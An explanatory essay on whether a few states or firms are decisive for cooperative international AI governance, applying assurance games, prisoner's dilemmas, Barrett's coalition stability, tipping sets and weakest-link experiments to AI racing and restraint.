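# Whether a few actors are decisive for reaching cooperative international AI governance

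## What would make a state or firm decisive for an AI agreement?

In an international AI agreement, states, companies or both accept common obligations about how they develop and use artificial intelligence. Under a light agreement, governments might promise to notify one another of serious incidents, or settle on tests that a new model has to pass before release. A more demanding agreement might cap the computing power ("compute") used to train a single system, or temporarily halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

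In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) forecast a patchwork of overlapping bodies rather than a single treaty or agency that would do all this. Some bodies would be open to every state, some would be restricted to a few like-minded ones, and some would include companies and civil society. They thought much of this patchwork would begin as non-binding declarations, because treaties take so long to negotiate and ratify. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 fits this description. Twenty-eight nations agreed there to commission an expert report on the state of the science, and Britain chose to include China.

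So part of designing an agreement is deciding who has to be in it. The usual answer is the United States, China and a handful of companies. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "decisive" means.

### Four senses of "decisive"

An actor is decisive, in the broad sense, if its choice changes whether an agreement is reached or works. It can have that power in four ways.

A state or firm may be a necessary actor, meaning that the agreement fails without it, whoever else joins. If one country held half the world's frontier compute, a global cap on training runs would fail without that country. Several actors may form a sufficient group, whose cooperation achieves the aim even if nobody else joins. If every company able to train a frontier model were in two countries, those two countries could cap frontier training by themselves. A tipping set is a smallest group whose joining makes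 it worthwhile for all the others to join. If a few large markets admitted only models that had passed a common safety test, developers everywhere else might adopt the test to keep their customers. A chokepoint holder controls an input that others cannot replace and can use it to make them comply. A state might do this if it hosted the only maker of a machine needed for advanced chips and refused to supply anyone who broke the cap.

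Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for another. Imagine four developers with a quarter of the world's frontier compute each, and a cap that works if it covers three quarters of the total. Any three of them form a sufficient group, yet no developer is necessary, because the remaining three can always manage without it. Now let the cap require full coverage. Each of the four becomes necessary, and only all four together suffice. The developers are the same as before; the agreement asks for more. (In general, an actor is necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient group.)

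A tipping set can be much too small to achieve the aim alone, since it works by influencing the decisions of others. A sufficient group may not lead anyone else to join, because outsiders who benefit anyway have less reason to contribute. Whether its members would find the effort worthwhile is a separate question, that of the minimum viable coalition. A chokepoint holder need not develop any frontier AI, and its power lasts until somebody builds a substitute for what it sells.

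### One situation, two stable outcomes

An actor may be able to tip others into an agreement or may have to compel them, depending on how they respond to its choice. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can do better by changing only its own. A situation may have one equilibrium or several. If it has several, even complete knowledge of every actor's interests is not enough to predict the outcome.

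Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their frontier development or race ahead. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it restrains. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it races. B faces the same comparison. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the joint race, although both states prefer the former. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. (Writers on AI also call it a trust dilemma or, more loosely, a coordination game.)

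What A does depends on what it expects of B. Let p be the probability that A attaches to B's restraint. Restraint then brings A an expected 4p, and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Restraint pays only if

4p > 2 + p, that is, p > 2/3.

A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even if it would much prefer that neither state did.

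If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does better by racing whatever it expects B to do. Racing gives A 5 instead of 4 if B restrains, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race.

An assurance game turns into a prisoner's dilemma gradually as T, the payoff to racing alone, rises. Restraint is the better choice when p, the probability that the other side also shows restraint, exceeds 2/(6 − T). That threshold is two thirds at T = 3, four fifths at T = 3.5 and 1 at T = 4. Above T = 4, no amount of trust is enough. Mutual restraint is therefore hardly easier to reach in an assurance game close to this boundary than in a prisoner's dilemma.

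Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas need different remedies. In an assurance game, both sides are willing to cooperate if they expect the other to, so anything that lifts p over the threshold is enough, whether inspections, a hotline or a record of small promises kept. An undated text from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends small steps of this kind between the United States and China, on the ground that trust is too low for a grand bargain. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, because racing alone yields 5. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by attaching a penalty of more than 1 to racing alone.

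The two games also differ in which actors can be decisive. In the assurance game, if a state visibly restrains first, its rival gets 4 from restraining too and only 3 from racing, so it follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would get 4 from restraining and 5 from racing, so leading by example does not work. The decisive actor is then whoever can impose the penalty for racing, perhaps a state or firm that controls a chokepoint.

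### Which game is AI development?

People who see a prisoner's dilemma begin with how much the winner of an AI race would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could mean being behind permanently, which would give either side a strong reason to break out of an arms-control deal. The commentator Hunter Ash added that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a state can build a bomb without firing it, whereas on the safety advocates' own view building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and the loser cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that the deterrence argument fails for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below a threshold "well north of 50%". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, largely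 assumes a prisoner's dilemma wherever no third party enforces the rules.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, answers Ash with a calculation. Suppose winning the race with a controllable system is worth W, losing control of it is a loss of D, and the chance of losing control is q. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. A lone builder expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, a state that trusts its rival not to build prefers not to build either, so the game is an assurance game. The threshold is indeed 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, but only 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad. A reader objected that a leader might count escape from ageing and death among the benefits of winning, which would raise the threshold.

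The reply to Ash is sound, but it concerns only whether an agreement could be stable. Applying the belief test to the post's payoffs is less reassuring. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a rival's victory is as bad as one's own is good. If the chance of losing control is 15 per cent, a state must be at least 63 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate. At 20 per cent, that threshold falls to 44 per cent, but it rises to about 62 per cent if defeat is three times as bad. The fear of losing, which Ash stressed, therefore affects how much the rivals must trust each other, though not which game they are playing.

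Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) draw the same kind of boundary using different variables in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and an assurance game if it is smaller. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at one quarter, the boundary is at c = 2. Despite the report's title, Abraham, Kavner and Moon do not claim to know which game describes the real race.

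Their setup also assumes that the shared cost is incurred in full once one country accelerates, so the other loses nothing more by joining in. A joint race therefore remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. This assumption is doubtful. If a second racer made catastrophe even more likely, a country could be better off holding back even when its rival was racing.

Players can also escape a prisoner's dilemma if they meet indefinitely, because they can punish defection in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would arrive once and end the game, so the threat of punishment works only while AGI seems distant enough for the payoffs before it arrives to matter.

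Several writers doubt that winning an AI race is worth as much as the argument for racing requires. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a standard prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 4. It lowers the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a leader may never dominate anyone if rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing is then no longer always better than restraint, but it is never worse, and restraint does equally well only if a state is certain that its rival will also hold back. To break that tie, the argument needs the further benefits of cooperation, which the paper also defends.

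*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that same advantage makes it dangerous to pursue. Nuclear-armed rivals would have a motive to attack before anyone completes it, and a system able to overwhelm armies would also be the worst one to lose control of. On this view, A and c rise together. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent and list this assumption among their model's limitations.

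Rivals also differ in strength. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard who each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. When losing control would be bad enough, both choose to pause. Between these cases, the outcome can depend on whether they trust each other. But under some conditions a worried leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. An agreement then needs the laggard's consent, which the leader's restraint does not secure. They think the room for a moratorium is small at present but growing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition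 on superintelligence. Dung is one of the seven, so the paper is not wholly independent of *Against racing to AGI*.

Both sides may also prefer racing over joint caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which, in any single round, two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it gives the two sides nothing to negotiate. Over the whole race, two safe developers expect 59 each, and two unsafe ones expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint caution therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the accumulated risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

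Some of the disagreement arises because writers have different agreements in mind. Babic and Wong, who argued in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race, were thinking partly of preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other's threat. A state gains little by secretly neglecting a hotline meant to prevent such mistakes. Aschenbrenner was writing about restraint just before superintelligence, when a party that cheated might gain a great deal, so both views could be right. Verbal descriptions also do not determine the payoffs very precisely. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model match 604 AI risks to six standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them, though the instructions allowed multiple matches.

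In the formal models, a higher risk of catastrophe favors cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding cumulative existential risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms always race when disaster risk is low, may race or hold back when it is intermediate, and do not settle into a permanent race when it is high. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because restraint will become attractive in any model with a large enough loss that falls on everyone, and nobody has measured that loss.

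Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how long a technical lead lasts and whether it gives the leader power over a rival. It also depends on how much danger racing adds, including how much a second racer adds to the danger from the first. Other factors are how close the rivals are and whether each could detect a breakaway early enough to respond. Until we know these facts, we can't say flatly that AI development is or isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

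Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, and their beliefs may differ. Suppose A believes the first table above, where the payoff for racing alone is 3, while B believes that payoff is 5. B races whatever it expects A to do. If A understands this, it races too. One tempted party is enough to prevent restraint that the other sincerely wants, and in that sense the most tempted party can be decisive.

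### The test

A state or firm is decisive for an AI agreement if the outcome would have been different had it chosen differently. Signing the agreement is little proof of this. If a government signs up to testing standards that its companies already meet for commercial reasons, and the testing would have continued without the government, then the government was not decisive.

The test for whether an actor is decisive depends on the sense of the word. An actor is necessary if the agreement would fail without it, even with the others doing their best to make it work. A group is sufficient if the agreement would still succeed with everyone else removed. A tipping set matters because of how others react to it, so the test is who else would have joined if these few had stayed out. For a chokepoint holder, the test is what its customers would have done had it kept supplying them, and how soon they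 could have bought or built a replacement.

The test sometimes has to cover groups as well as single actors. In the example of the four equal developers and a cap that needs three of them, all four had signed up, so the agreement would have survived if any one had left, but not if any two had.

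## When can a small group supply cooperation for everyone?

If a few states held back their AI development, states that had done nothing would be safer too. Economists call such a benefit a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude those who did not help provide it. Every state would like the others to hold back in its place, so even a group that could provide this safety by itself may never try.

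In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a shared interest is not enough to make a group act on it, and that the exceptions are mostly small groups. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the public good that it would provide it even if it had to bear the whole burden. Suppose one state loses 10 and gains 12 by restraining itself. It will do so whatever the others do, and they will benefit for free. But it will usually do less than would be best for the group, because it ignores the benefits to the others.

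Thomas Schelling generalized the idea in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). He defined k as the smallest number of participants who come out ahead by cooperating even if everyone else free rides (enjoys the benefit without contributing). In Olson's privileged group, this minimum viable coalition has one member. If k is three, three states gain by acting together, though none would gain by acting alone.

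### Does cooperation need a dominant state?

In the 1970s, several international relations scholars argued that an open world economy depends on one dominant state, or hegemon. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) traces this "hegemonic stability theory" to Olson's model. In that model's terms, the hegemon is the member large enough to supply the collective good for everyone.

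Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory conflates benevolent leadership, in which the hegemon supplies the good itself, with coercive leadership, in which it makes others contribute. Both versions of the theory assume that the good is public and that states cannot act collectively. If a few mid-sized states can act together, the theory fails even for public goods. Snidal concluded from formal models that a hegemon's decline may leave states collectively better off, with the benefits shared more fairly.

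Invented numbers show how this could happen. Let restraint cost any state 10. A dominant state values each act of restraint, its own or another's, at 12, and nine small states value each act at 1. The dominant state restrains alone, which leaves it with 2 and gives the others 1 each. Now let its stake fall to 4 while the stakes of two small states rise to 4. None of these three would act alone, but if all three restrain, each gets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. The declining state is no worse off than before, the two rising states have gone from 1 to 2, and the other seven get 3 instead of 1. (Had the three stakes settled at 3 each, cooperation would have ended, so decline does not always help.)

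### Barrett's coalition and its paradox

Schelling's k is the number of states that can gain by cooperating, but we can't infer from it whether those states will stay together or whether others will join them. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Barrett (1998) looked for self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

The simplest form of his model has N identical states. A state that restrains loses c, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. No state restrains by itself because b is smaller than c, but all would be better off if everyone did because Nb is larger than c. When z states restrain, each of them gets zb − c and every other state gets zb.

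Each state first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders choose separately. If k states have signed, an act of restraint costs one of them c and brings the group kb, so they restrain only if kb is at least c. The stable coalition is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition. (Barrett requires kb to exceed c, which matters only in case of a tie.)

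Take N = 10, c = 10 and b = 4. Two signatories together gain 8 from an act of restraint, which is less than it costs, and three gain 12, so k = 3. Each member gets 12 − 10 = 2, while each outsider gets 12. If a member left, it would save its cost of 10, but the other two would no longer gain from restraint and would give it up. The member would then get 0 instead of 2, so it stays. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get 16 − 10 = 6, half of what it gets by staying out, so it doesn't join. The agreement therefore stays at three members, although each state would get 30 if all ten restrained.

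If b falls to 1.2, eight signatories together would value an act at 9.6 and nine would value it at 10.8, so k rises to 9. If one of nine members leaves, the other eight stop acting and it loses its net gain of 0.8. The one outsider gets 10.8 while the nine act, and would get only 2 by joining.

| | b = 4 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable coalition | 3 | 9 |
| Payoff to each member | 2 | 0.8 |
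| Payoff to each outsider | 12 | 10.8 |
| Payoff to each state if all ten restrain | 30 | 2 |
| Total gain from the stable coalition | 90 | 18 |
| Total gain if all ten restrain | 300 | 20 |

Barrett's paradox of cooperation is that stable coalitions are large only when there is little to gain. In his most extreme example, where b is 1 and c is 149, an agreement among 150 states is stable, but each state gains only 1.

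The paradox arises because coalitions rely on the threat that cooperation will end if a member leaves. When restraint brings little benefit, every member has to take part for the group to break even, so one departure ends the agreement. If the benefit is large, the remaining members would rather carry on than stop, and a state that knows this can leave safely. But the paradox is a weaker guide to how useful an agreement is than it seems. In the table, the coalition of three produces five times as much as the coalition of nine, and looks worse only when compared with what full cooperation would have produced.

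Repeating the game helps less than one might expect. A threat to race forever after a single defection would sustain cooperation among any number of states if it were credible, but Barrett asks whether the punishers would rather forgive. Each punisher gets b while the offender makes amends by restraining alone, and Nb − c if they forgive and everyone restrains. With b = 4 and c = 10, a group of three would carry out the punishment because each punisher gets 4 from it and only 2 from forgiving. In a group of four, forgiving brings each punisher 6, so they would forgive, and the limit is again three.

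Barrett also assumes that signatories keep their promises. Better inspections would therefore not enlarge the coalition in his model, because the difficulty is getting states to sign. He limits the theory to states because firms that are legally allowed to cooperate can sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it.

The agreement would collapse if any member of the three-state coalition left, so each is decisive once it has signed. But no particular state is necessary to form the coalition, because any other could have taken its place. The model can't predict which three will sign. If the ten states decide in turn, however, the first seven decline and the last three have to sign, so states that decide early benefit from refusing. The stability check also assumes that no outsider replaces a member that leaves. A member that expected to be replaced would expect 12 from leaving, and would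 therefore leave.

The paradox doesn't depend on the linear form. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) derives it from general cost and benefit functions. In its model, large coalitions are stable only when cutting emissions is cheap, and countries acting independently could then achieve the same benefits.

### Unequal states and side payments

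Barrett's model assumes identical states, which poorly describes the United States, China and the states with no frontier developer. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models countries that differ in productivity and in whether pollution harms them. Countries join or leave a coalition one at a time, and they are more likely to make moves that would gain them more. In this model, a coalition of more than two countries is never stable unless leaving carries a cost.

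The paper's numerical example has four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. If each country acts alone, the four emit 15.7 units in total. If two of the vulnerable countries form a coalition, total emissions fall to 14.4, but the third vulnerable country would lose slightly by joining. If all four cooperated, they would emit 11.25. Measured in payoffs, the two-country coalition achieves only about a third of the gain from full cooperation.

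Coalitions of two or three countries are common in this literature. They are smaller than Barrett's linear model allows because countries in these models choose how much to emit, while states in the linear model either restrain themselves or don't. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that a coalition rewards a country for joining by doing more and punishes it for leaving by doing less. Doing somewhat less is a milder punishment than giving up entirely, so it deters fewer departures.

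Grabisch and colleagues then add a financial or reputational penalty for leaving. Once the penalty reaches 1.424, all four countries can form a stable coalition, but only if the country that pollution doesn't harm joins first, which happens about 19 per cent of the time. Otherwise the process still stops at two countries, because the penalty keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to join.

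Side payments alone could not hold the four countries together either. On the paper's figures, the full coalition has 27.8 to divide. The amounts each country would get if it were the only one to leave add up to 29.0, so any division gives at least one country less than it would get by leaving.

Side payments can still make a smaller agreement possible, and they can make a large state indispensable to it. In the linear model, suppose that each act of restraint costs c = 10, and that one large state values each act at 8.5 while nine small ones value it at 1. The small states can't sustain an agreement among themselves, since all nine together value an act at only 9. The large state and two small ones value it at 10.5, just above its cost. If these three restrain, the large state gains 15.5 and each small partner loses 7. If the large state then pays each partner 7.3, it keeps 0.9, each partner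 comes out 0.3 ahead, and the agreement collapses if any of the three leaves. The large state is necessary partly because it pays the others, since neither small state would sign without the payments.

When states are unequal, a coalition's size can also overstate what it achieves. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 result of Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Many states that have no frontier developers could likewise sign an AI treaty that restrains hardly anyone.

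Members can also offer one another benefits that outsiders don't get. In the linear model, an outsider to a working coalition loses c − b by joining, or 6 when b = 4, however many states have already signed. If members shared something worth more than 6 to each, such as safety research or access to chips, every outsider would want to join. Barrett suggests that the threat of trade sanctions can have a similar effect. Trade alone is less promising. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that adding world markets to the basic model can make stable agreements considerably larger, but emissions don't fall correspondingly.

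### Several smaller agreements

States could form many overlapping treaties instead of one. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019) compares these arrangements in a model with 100 identical players. A player can contribute to the coalitions it belongs to, belong without contributing, or stay outside. Players do not know what a contribution returns. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another's and tends to copy the other player if that player is doing better.

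With a single coalition, all members share the same result, so contributors always do worse than other members by the amount they give up. Cooperation then collapses, even when contributors would have got back at least as much as they gave up. With several coalitions, players can see that those with more contributors do better, and both membership and contributions rise.

This remedies ignorance but not free riding. Contributing spreads in the model only if a contributor's own share of the extra benefit exceeds its contribution. In the example with b = 4, a state contributes 10 and gets 4 back, and splitting the treaty into smaller ones wouldn't change that. The model also has no large player. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether several coalitions still do better when the largest player free rides in all of them, which is the most relevant case for AI.

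### How do the efforts combine?

In all these models, the benefit depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, which makes it a total-effort good. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that it need not. The benefit of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort. For example, if each owner on a low-lying island builds the dike along his own stretch of coast, the lowest dike determines whether the sea comes in. The benefit of a best-effort good depends on the largest effort, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and only the best shot matters.

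AI safety has parts that resemble each of these. A technique for keeping advanced systems under control would be a best-effort good if its inventor published it and others could use it. One well-funded laboratory could supply it, and might do so for its own benefit, so this case is the closest to Olson's privileged group. Restraint is a weakest-link good if one careless developer can cause global harm. A coalition then achieves little unless it includes everyone capable of causing that harm. If harm instead grows with the total amount of risky activity, a large coalition may be enough.

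Developers gain nothing by free riding in the weakest-link case. Suppose holding back lowers each of ten developers' payoffs by 10, and safety is worth 40 to each, but only if all ten hold back. A developer that races alone loses the benefit too, so this is an assurance game, and the minimum viable coalition is all ten. Holding back is worthwhile for a developer if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that all the others will too. If it treats its nine rivals' decisions as independent, it has to be about 86 per cent sure of each, compared with 50 per cent if it had only two rivals. So even when nobody wants to free ride, restraint is much harder to sustain among ten developers than among three.

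According to *The Corona-Pandemic*, which applies a weakest-link game to infectious disease, identical states need to agree on a common level of effort but have little use for a treaty. A treaty is more useful when states are unequal, because the state that wants to do least holds down the level for everyone. The treaty therefore raises the level only if it includes that state. For AI, this could mean that the most reluctant capable developer matters more than the most advanced one.

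How close AI is to the weakest-link case depends on how dangerous a single project is. Suppose each developer that races has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 per cent, ten racers create a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, which falls to 1 per cent if nine of them hold back. If the chance is 90 per cent, the risk is still 90 per cent after nine hold back. Someone who expects almost any careless project to end in disaster should therefore want every capable developer in the agreement, while someone who thinks each project adds a small risk can accept a few holdouts.

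Harm may also set in suddenly once total activity passes some threshold. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of warming above 2°C, and supposes that the world cannot stay below that level without cuts by large emitters such as China and the United States. A large emitter that expects enough others to act then has good reason to act too, because its own cuts prevent the catastrophe. But the paper also reports Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that countries lose this reason when they don't know where the threshold is, which turns the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows where such a threshold would be for AI, or whether there is one.

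## Can a few early members tip the rest into joining?

Early members can tip others into an agreement only if each new member makes joining more attractive to those still outside. This doesn't happen in Barrett's linear model, because an outsider gives up the same amount by joining however many states have already signed.

In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling diagrammed such situations with two lines, which show what an actor gets by joining and by staying out, depending on how many others have joined. The actor joins wherever the joining line is higher. If that line starts below the other and ends above it, the two cross at a tipping point. Actors want to be members only when membership is above that point, so an agreement with no members and one that includes everyone are both equilibria, while anything in between tends to grow or fall apart.

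*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2015, published in a journal in 2017) uses an experiment to compare three games. Five players each decide whether to contribute to a common good. The table gives one player's payoff.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: don't | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
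| Cheap tipping game: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Cheap tipping game: don't | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Costly tipping game: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Costly tipping game: don't | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns 3 more by keeping their contribution, so the payoff lines for keeping and contributing never cross. They cross between one and two other contributors in the cheap tipping game, and between two and three in the costly one. Contributors earn no more in either tipping game than in the prisoner's dilemma. The lines cross because free riders in the tipping games get a flat 5 instead of a share of what the others provide.

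This exclusion has to be fairly complete. Let each contribution bring every contributor 2 and every free rider a. In the costly game, a player with m other contributors then gets 2m by contributing and 5 + am by free riding, so contributing is better if

m > 5/(2 − a).

The tipping point is 2.5 when free riders get nothing, and 3.3 when they get a quarter as much as contributors. When they get half as much, it is 5. A player has only four others, so universal contribution is no longer an equilibrium. An AI agreement that made the whole world safer would let outsiders share most of that benefit, which leaves them little reason to follow the early members. (The weakest-link case is different, because the benefit doesn't appear until everyone has joined.)

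### Whose joining matters most?

*Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2010) defines a tipping set as a group of actors such that, if all of them join and everyone else chooses freely, the only equilibrium is for everyone to join. A tipping set is a smallest one if no smaller group within it is also a tipping set.

In the simplest example, each of ten players gets 0.5 by staying out or, by joining, 1 for every other member. Any single player can tip the rest by joining, because that raises the others' payoff to joining from 0 to 1. If staying out pays 4 instead, five players must join to tip the rest.

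The definition doesn't require the first members to want to go first. In the first version, a lone pioneer gets 0 instead of 0.5 until the others respond, and 9 afterwards. Heal and Kunreuther point out that going first is rational only if the game has further rounds in which the pioneer can recover the loss. In the second version, five players who join together lose nothing even at the start, because each already has four fellow members. Joining together can therefore remove the need for early members to accept a loss.

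Heal and Kunreuther also show which actors belong in the smallest tipping set when each actor's joining affects all the others equally. The set consists of the actors whose joining most raises the others' payoff from joining, so a state that is eager to sign but whose choice doesn't affect the others will join early without tipping anyone. AI powers probably don't meet the equal-effect condition, because one country's restraint may matter enormously to its main rival and hardly at all to a third country. In that case, there is no single ranking of countries by influence.

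In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, player 1 gets 0.91 by staying out, player 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10, while each member again gets 1 for every other member. If player 10 joins, player 1 follows for a payoff of 1, player 2 then follows for 2, and the cascade continues until all ten are in. No other player can start a cascade that reaches everyone. But player 10 gets only 9 when everyone has joined, so it would do better by staying out. This means universal membership narrowly fails to be an equilibrium, although Heal and Kunreuther treat it as one. The other nine gain about 40 between them if player 10 joins, so they could easily compensate it for the 0.1 it would lose.

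Cascades of this kind are fragile. Suppose player 4's payoff from staying out is 4.6 instead of 3.64. Players 10, 1, 2 and 3 still join, but four members are now too few to bring in player 4, and they are too few for player 5 too, so the cascade stops there. A modest change in one player's interests cuts membership from ten to four. To predict whether a few signatures would start a cascade, one would need to know each government's threshold quite precisely.

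### Five unequal actors

In an invented example where actors differ in size, five actors carry out all of some risky activity. A's share is 40%, B's is 25%, C's is 15%, and D and E have 10% each. Each complies with an agreement if the *other* complying actors have a combined share of at least 50%.

If nobody complies, everyone sees a complying weight of 0, so nobody starts. Full compliance is also stable, because A sees a weight of 60 and the others see more. No partial agreement is stable, because an outsider always sees at least as much complying weight as a member does and would therefore join.

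A and any one other actor can tip the rest into joining. Even A and D together weigh 50, which is enough for B, C and E to join. The agreement can also start without A, because B, C and either D or E together weigh 50 as well. That is enough to tip the rest, including A, which then finds it worthwhile to join.

A is needed to keep the agreement going. If A refused outright, B would see at most 35 and drop out, and the rest would follow. B and C are needed too, because A would see less than 50 if either stayed out. The agreement would survive if D or E stayed out, but not if both did. A, B and C are therefore necessary actors, although each is missing from at least one tipping set.

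If the threshold rises to 65, A, the largest actor, never joins voluntarily, because it sees at most 60 even when everyone else complies. Universal compliance is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and without A nobody else sees 65 either. An actor's own share doesn't count towards the total it sees, so an actor with a share of w per cent can never see more than 100 − w. If a payment or a penalty kept A in, B's joining would bring the total to 65, and C, D and E would follow. Whoever could provide that payment or penalty would therefore matter more than any number of small early members.

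The example assumes that all five need the same reassurance. A dominant state might need less, because the others threaten it less. If A still needed only 50 while the others each needed 65, universal compliance would again be stable.

Doubt that others will keep their promises has the same effect as a higher threshold. If the threshold is 50, as it was originally, but A thinks each promise is only 80 per cent likely to be kept, A counts the others' 60 as 48, which is below the threshold, and stays out. As with the two-thirds belief threshold in the two-state game, A may want the agreement to succeed and still refuse to join.

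### What people do in these games

A weakest-link game is hardest for early members, because one laggard spoils the result for everyone. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studies a version in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 as a level of effort. A player's payoff rises with the lowest number picked in the group and falls with the player's own number.

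Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) used nearly the same payoffs. Everyone earned 90 cents if all picked 7 and 30 cents if all picked 1, but a player who picked 7 while someone else picked 1 lost 30 cents. Nobody could gain by free riding, and everyone preferred the same outcome.

Even so, in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, all seven groups of 14 to 16 people had fallen to the lowest level after the third round, while 12 of the 14 fixed pairs settled on the highest level, 7. Weber pooled the results of several such studies and found that 86 per cent of pairs were at 7 in the fifth round, compared with 18 per cent of groups of three and no group of six or more.

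The collapse is less surprising because players need more confidence in each partner as the number of partners grows, as the ten developers did in the earlier weakest-link example. To pick 7 rather than 1, a player has to be 50 per cent sure of a single partner, but about 95 per cent sure of each partner when there are fifteen.

Unlike governments, these players couldn't talk to one another, so the results may be too pessimistic when applied to diplomacy. But Weber cites other experiments in which large groups had trouble coordinating even when they could communicate.

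Weber then tried growing large groups from small ones. Two people played first, and others joined on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine groups, the newcomers knew the group's earlier results. When these groups reached twelve members, three were still at 7, three were at 3, 4 or 5 (one soon fell to 1), and three had already fallen to 1. All five groups that began with twelve members fell to 1, as did all three groups whose newcomers didn't know the earlier results.

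Growing a group slowly can work, though the evidence is thin. In Weber's most cautious test, which counts each session as one observation, the difference between the informed groups and those that started large is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Admitting members was also risky. A group's minimum fell 34 times, and 24 of those drops coincided with somebody joining. One group came to expect a drop of one with every newcomer, and some members lowered their choices in advance.

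Weber's pairs had it easier than two AI powers would in one respect, because the ten people waiting to join had no effect on the pair's payoffs. Two governments could build a record of sharing incident reports in the same way, since the reports would still be useful if a third country stayed out. They could not build such a record with a cap on frontier training if developers elsewhere kept racing while the group was still small.

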